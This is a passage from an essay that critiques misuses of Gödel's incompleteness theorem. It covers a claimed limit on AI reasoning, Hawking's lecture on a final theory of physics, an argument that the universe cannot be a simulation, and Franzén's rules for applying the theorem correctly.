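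The theorem is correct, but the human advantage comes entirely from trusting the AI. Suppose Ann proves that Q halts by assuming that the AI is accurate. The AI can also prove that if it is accurate, Q halts. Ann can safely add the assumption that the AI is accurate, but if the AI added it, it would wrongly declare that Q always halts. Ann may not know that the AI is accurate either, and if it isn't, her proof establishes nothing.

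The asymmetry disappears if we apply the same definitions to Ann. If she too is accurate, and some algorithm, however complicated, produces her judgments, we can build a version of Q that checks records of her reasoning instead of the AI's. Ann must abstain on this program, but an AI that trusts her can prove that the program always halts. By the same standard, Ann doesn't reason at the AI's level. The argument would fail for her only if human judgment weren't algorithmic, which Lucas and Penrose failed to prove.

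A second AI that trusts the first could also solve the problem that the first can't, and so could a one-line program that always prints "Q always halts". Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't claim that human reasoning is superior, and that their result is more limited than Penrose's conclusion. But the phrase "human-level reasoning" could easily mislead readers, because under their definition an AI that resolved P versus NP would still fall short of human level if it abstained on Q.

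The result does matter for programs whose behaviour depends on the verdict of the AI checking them. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that such programs may become more common as AI systems become more general. Retraining the AI to recognise Q doesn't solve the problem, because the new AI has its own version of Q, but a separate checker can handle any particular case.

### A final theory of physics

In his 2002 lecture *Gödel and the end of physics*, Stephen Hawking gave up his earlier hope that physicists would find a complete theory of the universe. He argued that a physical theory is a mathematical model, so if some mathematical results are unprovable, some physical problems are unpredictable. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, which he posed as a question about dividing wooden blocks into two piles. But he acknowledged that for any particular number of blocks, a finite number of trials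 would give the answer.

Hawking also argued that we and our theories are part of the universe that the theories describe. A physical theory therefore refers to itself, as Gödel's sentence does, and we might expect it to be inconsistent or incomplete.

Both arguments are mistaken because knowing the laws is different from being able to derive everything that follows from them. Anyone can fully know the law of Rule 110, which fits in one sentence, but no algorithm can answer every question about the patterns it will eventually produce. Similarly, physicists with a final theory might know exactly how every particle behaves and still be unable to answer some questions about an unlimited future or an infinite material, as the undecidability of the spectral gap shows.

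Franzén also argued that if a theory of everything contains enough arithmetic, Gödel's theorem implies that its arithmetic is incomplete, but not that it leaves out anything about the physical world. According to the subtitle of Wolchover's article on the theorems, Gödel ruled out a mathematical "theory of everything". That is a reasonable summary for mathematics, but physicists use the phrase for a set of fundamental laws.

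Physicists being part of the universe doesn't close this gap. Wolpert's theorems limit what a predictor inside the world can predict, but they don't prevent it from knowing the world's laws. Physicists also don't need to derive the laws from axioms, because they can propose laws and test them by experiment. They may still never find a final theory, because the universe might have no finite set of fundamental laws, or because experiments might never reach the energies needed to find them. Gödel's theorem doesn't show that either is the case.

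### Whether the universe could be a simulation

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, go further than Hawking. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with a finite list of axioms. If it is consistent and contains arithmetic, it leaves some truths unproved. They suggest that these include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. Citing Lucas and Penrose, they say that non-algorithmic understanding can reach such truths. They therefore add an uncomputable list of truths to the theory and propose that nature contains something corresponding to it. Because a simulation is an algorithm and would leave this part out, they conclude that the universe can't be a simulation.

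Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that this confuses proving facts about a process with carrying it out. Redden's example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. No algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. But an ordinary computer runs the game easily, because finding the next state only requires applying the rules to the present one. A simulated universe would not need to prove theorems about itself before moving to its next state. Redden argues that ruling out a simulation on these grounds would require showing that nature does something no Turing machine can do.

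Redden is right about this, and the argument has other problems. Faizal and colleagues don't show that the state of a black hole is the kind of fact that Gödel's theorem makes unprovable. They state Chaitin's theorem as if every sufficiently complex sentence were undecidable, but ZFC proves many sentences far more complex than its axioms. They put the uncomputable part of the universe into their theory themselves, so the conclusion that no algorithm can reproduce it adds little. Even if our physics were uncomputable, the simulators might live in a universe where they could build a hypercomputer.

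None of this is evidence that the universe is a simulation. It shows only that incompleteness doesn't settle the matter.

### Franzén's rules

Franzén's book *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005) discusses many arguments of this type. They usually start from a correct theorem about formal systems and then apply it to something else without checking that it fits. Franzén's corrections suggest three rules for anyone who uses the theorem:

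1. Name the formal system. People have applied the theorem to the Bible and the US Constitution, which have no formal rules of proof.
2. Check the conditions. The system must be consistent, have axioms that a machine can list and contain enough arithmetic. The conclusion must also be about what the system can prove, which is where the arguments about final theories and simulations fail.
3. Apply the theorem to both sides. If a machine can't prove its own consistency, one has to ask how a human could know it, and whether the human's own reasoning is any easier to certify.

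*Systemic Constraints of Undecidability* (Bulin, 2025) shows why the second rule matters even when a theorem is correct. Bulin proves that if a system's output is uncomputable, and it can be computed from the output of one of the system's parts, then that part's output is uncomputable too. This follows immediately because combining computable steps gives a computable result. Bulin concludes that undecidability limits scientific modelling and even "the structure of experience". But the theorem applies only to systems whose output is already known to be uncomputable, and Bulin doesn't show that any brain, climate or economy is one. Ganguly's comparison between chaos and long chains of reasoning has a similar gap.

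By contrast, the argument that an error-free algorithm can find only finitely many busy beaver numbers follows all three rules. It specifies the algorithm's outputs, requires them to be correct, and applies equally to human mathematicians if their reasoning is algorithmic.
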